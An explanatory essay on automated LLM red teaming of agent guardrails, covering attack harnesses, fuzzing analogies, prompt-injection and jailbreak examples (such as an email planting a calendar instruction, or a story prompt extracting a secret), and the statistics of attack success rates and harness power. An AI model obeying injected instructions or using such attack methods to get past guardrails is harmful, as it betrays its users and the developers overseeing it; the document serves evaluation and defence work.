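# What LLM-driven red teaming of guardrails measures

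## Guardrails, attack harnesses and fuzzers: how each works

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. People originally did this work on AI systems, but developers now hand much of it to programs in which one language model writes attacks on another and uses the results to write new ones. The result is usually a single figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack goals that the program reached.

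These programs resemble fuzzers, and several are openly based on them. A fuzzer is an older tool that tests ordinary software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. People who build fuzzers have had decades to learn how such tests mislead. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 research papers on fuzzing and found problems in the evaluation of every one.

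### Agents and their guardrails

A large language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is software that wraps such a model and carries out actions based on that text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's usual parts: the model, a memory, a set of tools, and the outside environment that the tools reach. Some tools only fetch things, such as a web page or a file, while others change things by sending an email, overwriting a file or running a command. The software gives the user's request to the model, runs the tool call the model returns, and feeds the result back, repeating this until the model writes its final reply. For example, the browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser.

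A guardrail is a component around the agent that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions, and its position limits what it can catch. Most guardrails are either classifiers (small models that sort text into safe and unsafe) or separate language models instructed to check the agent. Some are plain rules, such as a list of web addresses that the agent may open.

An input guardrail checks the user's request before it reaches the model; in an agent, it may also check what the tools return. An output guardrail checks the model's reply. Llama Guard, a family of small open models that classify text by type of hazard, can do either. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that this falls short for agents because Llama Guard classifies a command that erases a disk based on the surrounding text, without accounting for the erasure being irreversible.

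Other guardrails therefore watch the tool calls. *AgentWall* (2026) presents one that intercepts tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the user's machine. A long task can involve hundreds of sequential calls, and checking each one slows the task down. To avoid this delay, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places a single check just before the final reply and gives the checking model the full record of calls and results. By then the calls have already run, so blocking the reply can't undo actions such as sending an email.

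Guardrails are only part of the protection, since developers also train the model itself to refuse bad requests. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard, template-style attack on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that failed because the Gemini model produced text expressing suspicion and did not follow the planted instruction. The paper attributes this to the model's training. A red team normally attacks the model and its guardrails together, and the following sections call this combination the target. Someone who sees only that an attack failed cannot tell which layer stopped it.

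### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the one who tries to make the model break its rules. Suppose a firm runs an office agent with access to mail and calendar, and has told it to keep the theme of the summer party secret. An employee asks for the theme, and the agent refuses. She asks again within a story in which a character would naturally mention the theme, and the agent tells her.

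A second employee, who has no plans to interfere with the party, asks the agent to summarise this morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to add a calendar entry about feeding the ducks. This is a prompt injection. A third party has hidden an instruction in data that the agent reads, without the user's knowledge.

The duck request passes several points on its way, and a request involving a stolen password would follow the same path. The employee's own request is harmless, so the input guardrail correctly lets it through. The model then calls the mail tool, which returns the stranger's line with the rest of the mail. The model now has the user's order and the stranger's order as text with no hard boundary between them, which is the root of the problem. An input guardrail that scans tool results may remove the line. If it doesn't,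 the model may still ignore the line, or it may call the calendar tool. A guardrail on tool calls can then compare the new calendar entry with the user's request for a summary and block the call because the two don't match. If that check also misses, the entry is added to the calendar, and the output guardrail has only a harmless summary to inspect.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. They add that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data. Terminology varies, and Kim and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for malicious instructions in the user's input and "indirect" for hidden ones. Here "prompt injection" always means the hidden kind.

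### The loop inside an attack harness

An attack harness is a program that generates attacks, runs them on the target, scores them and uses the scores to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues find the same four steps in most harnesses: propose, score, select and update.

1. **Propose.** The attacker model, the language model inside the harness, writes one or more candidates. In the office example these would be different wordings of the line in the stranger's email.
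2. **Score.** The harness runs each candidate on the target and grades the outcome. The part that decides whether the attack succeeded is the judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person.
3. **Select.** The harness keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** It changes something in the light of the scores, such as the pool of candidates, the instructions to the attacker model or that model's internal weights, and starts again.

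How well a harness searches depends heavily on the scoring step. If the score is only yes or no and every attempt has failed so far, all the candidates score the same and the harness is guessing at random. Nasr and colleagues avoided this in one of their attacks by giving the attacker model the target's output and a grade from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model, so that a near miss scores higher than a flat refusal.

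Harnesses differ mainly in how they search. In the simplest kind, the attacker model repeatedly refines one prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a harness of this kind called PAIR, in which the attacker model revises each failed prompt using the target's reply and the judge's score. PAIR ran 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three rounds in each, so it used at most 90 queries per goal, and it stopped early if one conversation succeeded.

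Tree search pursues several lines of attack at once. The method in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) has three settings: how many refinements to make of each prompt, how many prompts to keep after each round, and how many rounds to run. With one refinement per prompt and no prompts discarded, the method reduces to PAIR.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, selects some as parents and uses a language model to generate variants of them. The version by Nasr and colleagues groups the attacks by length and diversity and keeps the best candidate in each group, so that one early success does not displace all the other attacks.

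Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the attacker model's weights so that the kinds of attack that earned a reward become more likely. These attackers vary widely in scale. *PISmith* (2026) describes a harness whose default attacker has only four billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed a much larger effort, an internal attacker called GPT-Red, in July 2026. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). GPT-Red learned by self-play. *PISmith* explains that the attacker earns reward for a successful injection, while a population of defender models earns reward for resisting and finishing the original task, so each side's task gets harder as the other improves.

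Some methods fall outside these families. Gradient-based methods compute which small changes to the text would push the model towards a forbidden answer, but they usually need access to the model's internals, and Nasr and colleagues still call them unreliable. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the attack program rather than individual prompts, keeping each edit that raises the score and reverting the rest. Producing two sets of 200 attack prompts took about 15 hours and cost $116.

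### The fuzzing loop

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) credits the word "fuzz" to Barton Miller and his co-authors, who used it in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Fuzzers have since become more selective, and Klees and colleagues describe the loop that most of them now follow.

The tester first supplies some seeds, or starting inputs, such as a few ordinary picture files for an image viewer. The fuzzer chooses a seed from its queue, mutates it by flipping some bits or cutting out a chunk, and runs the program on the result. It records what it can observe. If the observation counts as interesting, the fuzzer adds the mutated file to the queue, where it can be chosen and mutated again. Otherwise the fuzzer drops it. The fuzzer repeats this process until it reaches some goal or runs out of time. Different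 fuzzers carry out these steps differently, and much of the research consists of new ways to do one of them.

Fuzzers are classed as black-box, white-box or grey-box by how much they observe of the program. A black-box fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's code, often by treating the input as a set of unknowns and solving for values that would send the program down a chosen path. A grey-box fuzzer falls between the two, adding light monitoring to the program to record, for example, which branches of the code each input reached. Manès and colleagues admit that the boundaries between these categories are not always clear.

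The information a fuzzer has about a program can greatly reduce the number of tries it needs to find a bug. Suppose a bug can be reached only when four bytes of the input have exactly the right values. A black-box fuzzer that picks all four at random passes that check about once in 4.3 billion tries (256⁴). *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) makes the same general point about black-box fuzzing, that random changes hardly ever satisfy such conditions. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, a grey-box fuzzer records a new branch whenever one more byte is right, keeps that input and builds on it. If each try changes one of the four bytes at random, each correct byte takes about 1,000 tries on average, so the fuzzer passes the check after about 4,000. A white-box fuzzer could solve for the bytes directly, though each run takes much more computation.

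A harness whose every attempt meets the same flat refusal is in the position of the black-box fuzzer. The two loops match part by part:

| Part | Fuzzer | Attack harness |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Ordinary input files, or an empty file | Known attack templates, or just a goal and instructions for the attacker model |
| Mutation | Random or guided changes to bytes | The attacker model rewrites the text |
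| Feedback | Crash or no crash; in grey-box fuzzing also the branches reached | Success or failure; often also the target's reply, a critic's grade or the sequence of tool calls |
| Oracle (what decides that a test found a fault) | A crash, or a breach of a stated security policy | The judge |
| Stopping rule | A time limit, or the first crash | A query limit, or the first success on each goal |

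LLM-driven red teaming differs most from fuzzing in its oracle, the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Whether a program crashed is rarely disputed. A rule can often judge prompt injection just as well, because it only has to check for a specific result, such as an entry added to a calendar. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated mail, travel, banking and messaging tasks, includes a hand-written check of this kind for every injected task. For a jailbreak, a person or a model has to read the reply and decide whether it broke the rules. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard for this, a model that other developers install as a guardrail. Chance also matters more in red teaming, because the same attack may work on an agent once and then fail nine times in a row, whereas a file that crashes a program will usually crash it again.

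### Fuzzers for language models

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, openly modelled their harness on AFL, the best-known grey-box fuzzer. Their seeds were jailbreak templates that people had posted online. One language model mutated the templates, a second judged the replies, and the loop ran until the query budget was used up. AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, whereas GPTFuzzer kept only the templates that succeeded, so Yu and colleagues call it a black-box fuzzer. FuzzLLM, LLM-Fuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM also build on jailbreak templates. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, list these three alongside PAIR and tree search.

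*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design, previously used for jailbreaking chatbots, to prompt injection against agents. Its mutations are deliberately basic, and small helper models can carry them out. They shorten, expand or rephrase a seed, cross it with another, or write a similar one. To get more information from a yes-or-no signal, the scoring adds a bonus for any seed that succeeds on a task where all earlier seeds failed.

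Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the method grey-box. Code branches were no use as feedback, because an agent runs much the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. They instead recorded the sequence of tool calls, which reflects what the model chose to do, and kept any attack that produced a new sequence, successful or not. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and 100 agent runs for each user task, their harness achieved 70.7% of the injected tasks, against 37.7% for a black-box harness they wrote for comparison. More of the gain came from better mutations, which present the injected task as a necessary step in the user's own, than from the feedback. With the feedback switched off, the harness still achieved 59.6%. On the hard tasks, which need many steps, switching it off cut success from 43.3% to 21.6%.

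So the same agent with the same defences looks nearly twice as weak under one harness as under another. In a more extreme case, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter attacker model directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. When tested on 560 prompt injection cases, the attacker scored 0% against both models.

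The reason was that the training method learns by comparing attempts within a group, so a group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and a group has *K* attempts, the probability that the group is useful is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. When *s* is 0.001 and *K* is 8, fewer than 1% of groups are useful, and when *s* is zero, none are. Yin and colleagues then trained the same small model against an easier target, GPT-5-nano, followed by Luna and finally Terra. Given ten attempts per case, it now succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. When they skipped the Luna stage, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases against Terra.

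Luna and Terra were no weaker at the end of this than at the start, so the first result of zero successful attacks reflected the attacker's limits. When Moshood and colleagues find no valid failure in their own tests, they write "no counterexample observed" and do not call the safety claim verified. A successful attack can also be misleading, because it may have come from one lucky attempt in ten or from a judge's mistake.

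## What a successful or a failed attack proves

One valid break proves that the target has a weakness. If a single email gets the office agent to add the duck reminder, then emails of that kind can work on that version of the agent with those guardrails. A failed attack shows only that this attacker did not find a break in the attempts it had.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing software can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all and prove that none of them fails. This is impractical for an agent that reads free text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

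The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to red teaming. A team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, because teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers searched.

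A reported success may not be valid, because a judge can count a break that never happened. The harness in *Agentic Security* (2026), for example, scored refusals as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. After a genuine break, the developer still doesn't know how often the attack works or how much skill it takes.

### What the attack success rate estimates

Developers report the attack success rate (ASR) to show how often attacks work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the name misleading because the ASR counts goals, not attacks. For a goal such as making the agent reveal a password, a harness may try one attack or several hundred, and the goal often counts as met if any attack succeeds.

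If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, this chance is about 98% for 392 attempts, the number used in one published method. The same target can therefore have an ASR of 1% or 98%, depending on the number of attempts, and some published comparisons include ASRs based on very different numbers of attempts.

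Two agents can also have the same ASR on one attempt but very different ASRs over several. Suppose agents A and B both have an ASR of 20% over 100 goals with one attempt per goal. On agent A, 20 goals always succeed and the other 80 never do. On agent B, every goal succeeds one time in five. After ten attempts per goal, A's ASR is still 20%, while B's has risen to 89%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models when they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of goals met at least once in 49 attempts rose, because many goals that had almost no chance of success gained a small one.

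Their framework treats the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack meets a goal, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. That probability has a definite value only once someone specifies the success criteria, the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack. The success criteria define which behaviour counts as a break. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions include the attack method, the attacker's knowledge and the resources available. In a test, a judge stands in for the success criteria and a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals.

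For the office agent, a developer might ask how often a stranger who can send ten emails, but cannot see the agent's replies, gets it to create a calendar entry. Unlike "How robust is the agent?", this question is specific enough to answer with an estimate.

In LLM-driven red teaming, the attacker model is one of the conditions under which ASR is measured. An ASR measured with a weak attacker model can be a good estimate of how often that attacker succeeds, but presenting it as the success rate of attackers in general is a mistake.

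Conceptual coherence is one of two requirements that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing ASRs. It means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be a poor way to judge which drug is better. A test that finds an agent more vulnerable to attacks with crime goals than to those with adult-content goals may have a similar problem, since the crime goals may be easier to achieve.

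A test has measurement validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one clearly asked for something the rules forbade, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported an ASR of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so many of the successes it counted may have been answers to acceptable questions. A judge that errs more often on one target than on another also undermines validity, because it can make equally robust targets look different.

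### Three hundred failed attempts

Suppose a harness makes 300 attempts on an agent and all of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1%. A success rate above 1% would produce 300 failures less than 5% of the time, and in this sense 1% is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use a shortcut and divide three by the number of patients. For 300 patients, this again gives 1%.

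Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 500 attempts, the developer would need about 29,200 test attempts without a success.

The true rate may be far below the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can mislead when people use them to make further predictions. If the developer began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the predicted chance that the 500-attempt attacker gets in is 62% after 300 failures. That starting assumption is also questionable, and the paper recommends using existing knowledge instead.

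Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends clean results, in which no reply is harmful, against critics who dismiss them. If a model gives harmful replies to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts like those in a fixed benchmark of 520, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single harmful reply would favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate should produce around five. The benchmark provides much weaker evidence about rarer harms. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Clean results can therefore be good evidence about how common a fairly frequent failure is, but they never settle whether a weakness exists.

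These calculations assume independent attempts, but attempts from attack harnesses rarely are. Many attacks are variants of one template, so they tend to fail together. Kaur gives a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

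Adaptive attacks violate the assumption more seriously. The attacker model writes its fortieth attempt after seeing 39 failures, so its chance of success changes and the outcomes depend on one another. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the 300 attempts were ten separate campaigns of 30, the developer has only ten trials. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26% per campaign.

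Differences between goals can also cause the opposite error. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed at that rate, but the reported success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the 17.8% is an average of easy cases and cases where the attack almost never succeeds. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, so that result did not predict the model's vulnerability in the graphical interface.

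### The power of a harness

The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about a trial that found no side effects, namely how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. In red teaming, the number of patients corresponds to the number of attempts, and thoroughness corresponds to the power of the harness, which is the probability that it finds a weakness of a given kind if the target has one.

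Suppose that before testing, a developer puts the probability of a certain weakness at 0.8, and the harness then finds nothing. Either the weakness exists and the harness missed it, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − power), or there is no such weakness, which has probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weakness exists despite the failed test is

0.8 × (1 − power) / (0.8 × (1 − power) + 0.2)

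With a power of 0.1, this comes to 0.72 / 0.92, or about 0.78, so the test has changed almost nothing. With a power of 0.7 it is 0.55, and with a power of 0.95 it is 0.17. All three tests could produce the same report, with the same number of attempts and no successes. The small attacker model at first scored zero against GPT-5.6-Luna but succeeded in 93.8% of cases after training in stages, so its first test had almost no power.

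Whether running a weak harness again helps depends on why its power is low. If each run has an independent 10% chance of finding an existing weakness, ten runs have a combined power of about 65%, and ten failures lower the probability that a weakness exists from 0.8 to 0.58. But a power of 10% may also mean that the harness can find one weakness in ten and will never find the other nine. In that case, ten failures lower the probability only to 0.78.

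The example assumes that the harness never breaks an agent that lacks the weakness. Kaur drops this assumption and compares how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models with how often it succeeds against acceptably safe ones. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. A fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as much. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failure doesn't change the odds, so a high ASR doesn't prove that a test is good.

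To estimate power, a developer has to run the harness on a target known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them.

### Guardrail or agent

An attack on a guarded agent normally has to pass the guardrail and then get the agent to comply:

P(break) = P(pass) × P(comply given pass)

Suppose a weak attacker model writes blunt requests. The guardrail lets 90% of them through, and the agent complies with 2% of those, so the ASR is 1.8%. A developer who reports this as the guardrail's result credits the guardrail with the agent's refusals. If a better attacker's requests pass just as often but persuade the agent 60% of the time, the ASR is 54%, even though the guardrail performed identically in both tests.

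*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured a case like this on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. One of the guardrails was a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmful requests in three forms: in plain words, with one precomputed string added to every request, and wrapped in fluent sentences chosen by a search algorithm.

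| Form of attack | Requests blocked by the filter | ASR with the filter | ASR with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Fixed string added | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| Fluent sentences | 0% | 72% | 74% |

A developer who tested only with plain requests would see an ASR of 7% and might credit the filter, even though it had done nothing. If the developer tested only with the fixed string instead, the filter would seem perfect.

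*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often guardrails intervened and how often jailbreaks ended in harm for agents acting in a simulated household. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the jailbreaks ended in harm inside the simulation, so the agent failed to carry out more than half of them even with nothing blocking it. With RoboGuard, which checks the agent's plans against safety rules, 23.9% ended in harm. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the jailbreaks, so it can't account for most of the three quarters that did no harm.

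The multiplication is a simplification for guardrails like this one. RoboGuard can send a rejected plan back to the agent for revision, and Wang and colleagues think this explains the low harm rate. Intervening also doesn't always prevent harm. RoboSafe, a guardrail that checks each action, let 4.0% of attempts pass under one type of attack, yet 4.4% ended in harm, presumably because it sometimes intervened too late. Still, a developer can separate the two factors fairly well by logging the guardrail's verdict on every attempt and running the same attacks with the guardrail switched off.

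### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness is how well a target withstands attacks drawn from some distribution. Worst-case robustness is how well it withstands the best attack possible under the stated conditions.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a small experiment in which the average success rate was far below that of the best attack. The experimenters gave a small open model a summarising task that contained a planted instruction, and ran 24 trials at each of six levels of attack. The success rates were 4.2%, 20.8%, 50.0%, 4.2%, 0% and 4.2%. They average about 14%, but an attacker who knows which level works best will use it every time. By the paper's calculation, a protective instruction in the model's prompt lowers the chance of success within ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. With so few trials, each measured rate could be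 off by about 20 percentage points, but the broad pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ASR from a harness falls between an average case and a worst case. The harness searches for the best attack on each goal but averages the results over all goals, and it can find only attacks that its attacker model can write within the budget. Leaving aside chance and judge errors, the ASR is a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve. More failed attempts by the same method do not turn it into an upper bound.

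*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many attempts with one kind of attack can give a precise success rate for that attack without measuring a model's resistance to other kinds. The study tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role play, had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which an attacker model rewrote its prompt after each refusal, so a developer who used only the templates would have missed them.

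Average-case figures also depend on whether the test resembles actual use. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without one, nobody can measure how closely a test resembles the average attack on a deployed agent.

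### Regression tests and unskilled attackers

The ASR is still useful for regression testing. A developer can run the same harness on each new version of an agent, with the same goals, attempts and judge, to check whether a change broke something that used to work. A limited attacker matters less here because it is equally limited against both versions. If the ASR jumps from 2% to 15% after an update, the update has probably made the agent less secure, even if a skilled attacker would have scored 60% both times. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats fixed test sets as useful for comparison, but it also treats discovering new failures as part of a red team's job.

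Small changes are harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, has a 23% chance. Even if all of a harness's attacks fail on both versions, the new version can be much less resistant to better attackers. If the developer has trained the new version on the test prompts, a lower ASR may show only that the model has learnt to refuse those prompts.

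A weak attacker model is also a reasonable choice when the developer wants to know about unskilled attackers. Anyone can copy jailbreak templates posted online, which were the source of GPTFuzzer's seeds. A modest attacker with a few attempts may be the right way to estimate how often such copying works, and a stronger one would overstate the risk. The estimate holds only until a skilled attacker publishes a better template, because unskilled attackers can copy the new one just as easily.

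## The attacker model: what changes when it is weaker than the target

Developers have practical reasons to use a weaker attacker model. A harness may call the attacker thousands of times, so price matters. A model with strong safety training may also refuse to write attacks, which is why Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, chose attackers with weaker safety training. The attacker is therefore often older or smaller than the agent it attacks, and a low ASR may reflect the difference between the two models more than the strength of the guardrail.

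### The capability-gap study

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measured how much the difference in capability between attacker and target matters. It tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. The study covered jailbreaks of chat models, not agents with guardrails. In all four of its attack methods, a language model writes persuasive prompts much as a human red teamer would. The attacker had up to 25 attempts to elicit each of the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

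The researchers first removed the attackers' own refusals, because a refusal to attack would otherwise have looked like a failed attack. A developer who uses an ordinary commercial model as the attacker has the same problem, and should at least count how often it refuses.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For any one target, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the capability gap changed. Much weaker attackers almost never succeeded, success rose steeply as the attacker's capability approached the target's, and it levelled off once the attacker was much more capable.

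The formula for this curve uses logits. The logit of a proportion *x* is ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which is zero at 50% and spreads out values close to 0% or 100%. The curve is then a straight line:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

Here *k* sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and *b* sets the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable. The median values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

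Suppose a developer uses an attacker that scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro against a target that scores 0.85. The logits of these scores are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. The logit of the predicted ASR is 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79, or about −2.94, which gives an ASR of 5%. If the two models had equal scores, the gap would be zero and the predicted ASR would be 31%. If the stronger model attacked the weaker one, the predicted ASR would be 80%.

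These are rough predictions, because each target has its own *k* and *b*. For a target with the median *k*, the 5% rises to 12.5% if *b* is one unit higher and falls to 1.9% if it is one unit lower.

The evidence is also better for the attacker's part of the formula than for the target's. When the target stays the same, subtracting its score just shifts the line by a constant, so the fit for that target shows only how success depends on the attacker. The claim that a target's own capability protects it rests on comparing targets that differ in many other ways, including how much safety training they received.

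### What a low ASR from a weak attacker is worth

For the pair in the example, the median curve predicts an ASR of 5% even without a guardrail. A developer who reports a 5% ASR as evidence that a guardrail works therefore needs to know what the same attacker would have scored with the guardrail switched off.

Even with that comparison, a weak attacker makes the guardrail's effect hard to see. The table is for a target that scores 0.85 and a guardrail that halves every attacker's success rate. The last column gives the number of goals a developer would have to test in each condition, guardrail on and guardrail off, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the goals are independent.

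| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR, guardrail off | ASR, guardrail on | Goals needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 0.75 | 13% | 6.6% | about 320 |
| 0.85 | 31% | 16% | about 110 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 25% | about 55 |
| 0.95 | 79% | 39% | about 20 |

With 50 goals, the weakest attacker would succeed two or three times on average without the guardrail and about once with it. Those counts are so close that a developer could not tell from them whether a guardrail halves the risk or does nothing.

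Successes by a weak attacker are far more informative, because we can also use the curve to guess how better attackers would do. If the 0.62 attacker succeeds on 30% of goals where the curve predicts 5%, this target is much easier to break than a typical one with its score. If it still has the median *k*, an attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on about 79% of goals. The developer would not need a stronger attacker to know that something is wrong.

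Panfilov and colleagues also apply the rule to human red teamers, whom they treat as attackers of fixed capability. They forecast that such attackers may become ineffective against future models. If a skilled person counts as an attacker with a score of 0.90, the median curve predicts an ASR of 50% against a target at 0.85, 11% against one at 0.95 and 0.7% against one at 0.99.

An academic exam score is an odd summary of what a human attacker can do, so I wouldn't call those figures measurements of people.

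A person can also study one target for weeks or use a model to help, so human capability is not really fixed. Only direct trials can therefore settle whether people still beat strong targets.

### Safety training and exam scores

Resistance to attack usually rises with capability, but Meta's early Llama models were outliers in the study. They resisted attacks better than their modest benchmark scores would predict, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse.

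Capability and resistance to attack may rise together partly because newer models are also better trained against attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed attacks by OpenAI's internal attacker on a series of older GPT-5 models, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. That fits the capability-gap rule, but OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. A weak attacker's falling ASR across model generations therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from capability and how much from training against attacks.

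MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated particularly with high scores on the social-science questions, which suggests that persuasion matters. The logit scale also magnifies small differences between high scores. Moving from 0.95 to 0.97 changes the logit as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.63, so a few questions with wrong answer keys could noticeably shift the predicted ASR.

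GPT-Red is the clearest case of attack skill that a general benchmark would miss. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained them further on attacking, mixing in ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and the original GPT-5.5 the same harness and ten data-theft tasks. The target was OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from an earlier release. Over three runs each, the two attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new successful attacks.

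An attacker model can be more capable than its target overall and still miss weaknesses that a specialist finds. Replacing a weak attacker with a strong one helps, but the harness may still often miss attacks that would achieve the hardest goals.

### Small attackers trained on the target

Training can also make a small model an effective attacker. The four-billion-parameter attacker that scored zero against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 93.8% and 45.0% of cases, respectively, after training in stages. That training probably didn't make it much better at academic exams, so its capability gap to the targets would have stayed about as large as before. The median curve describes attackers that rely on general ability and instructions, so it is a poor guide to how well an attacker trained against the target will do.

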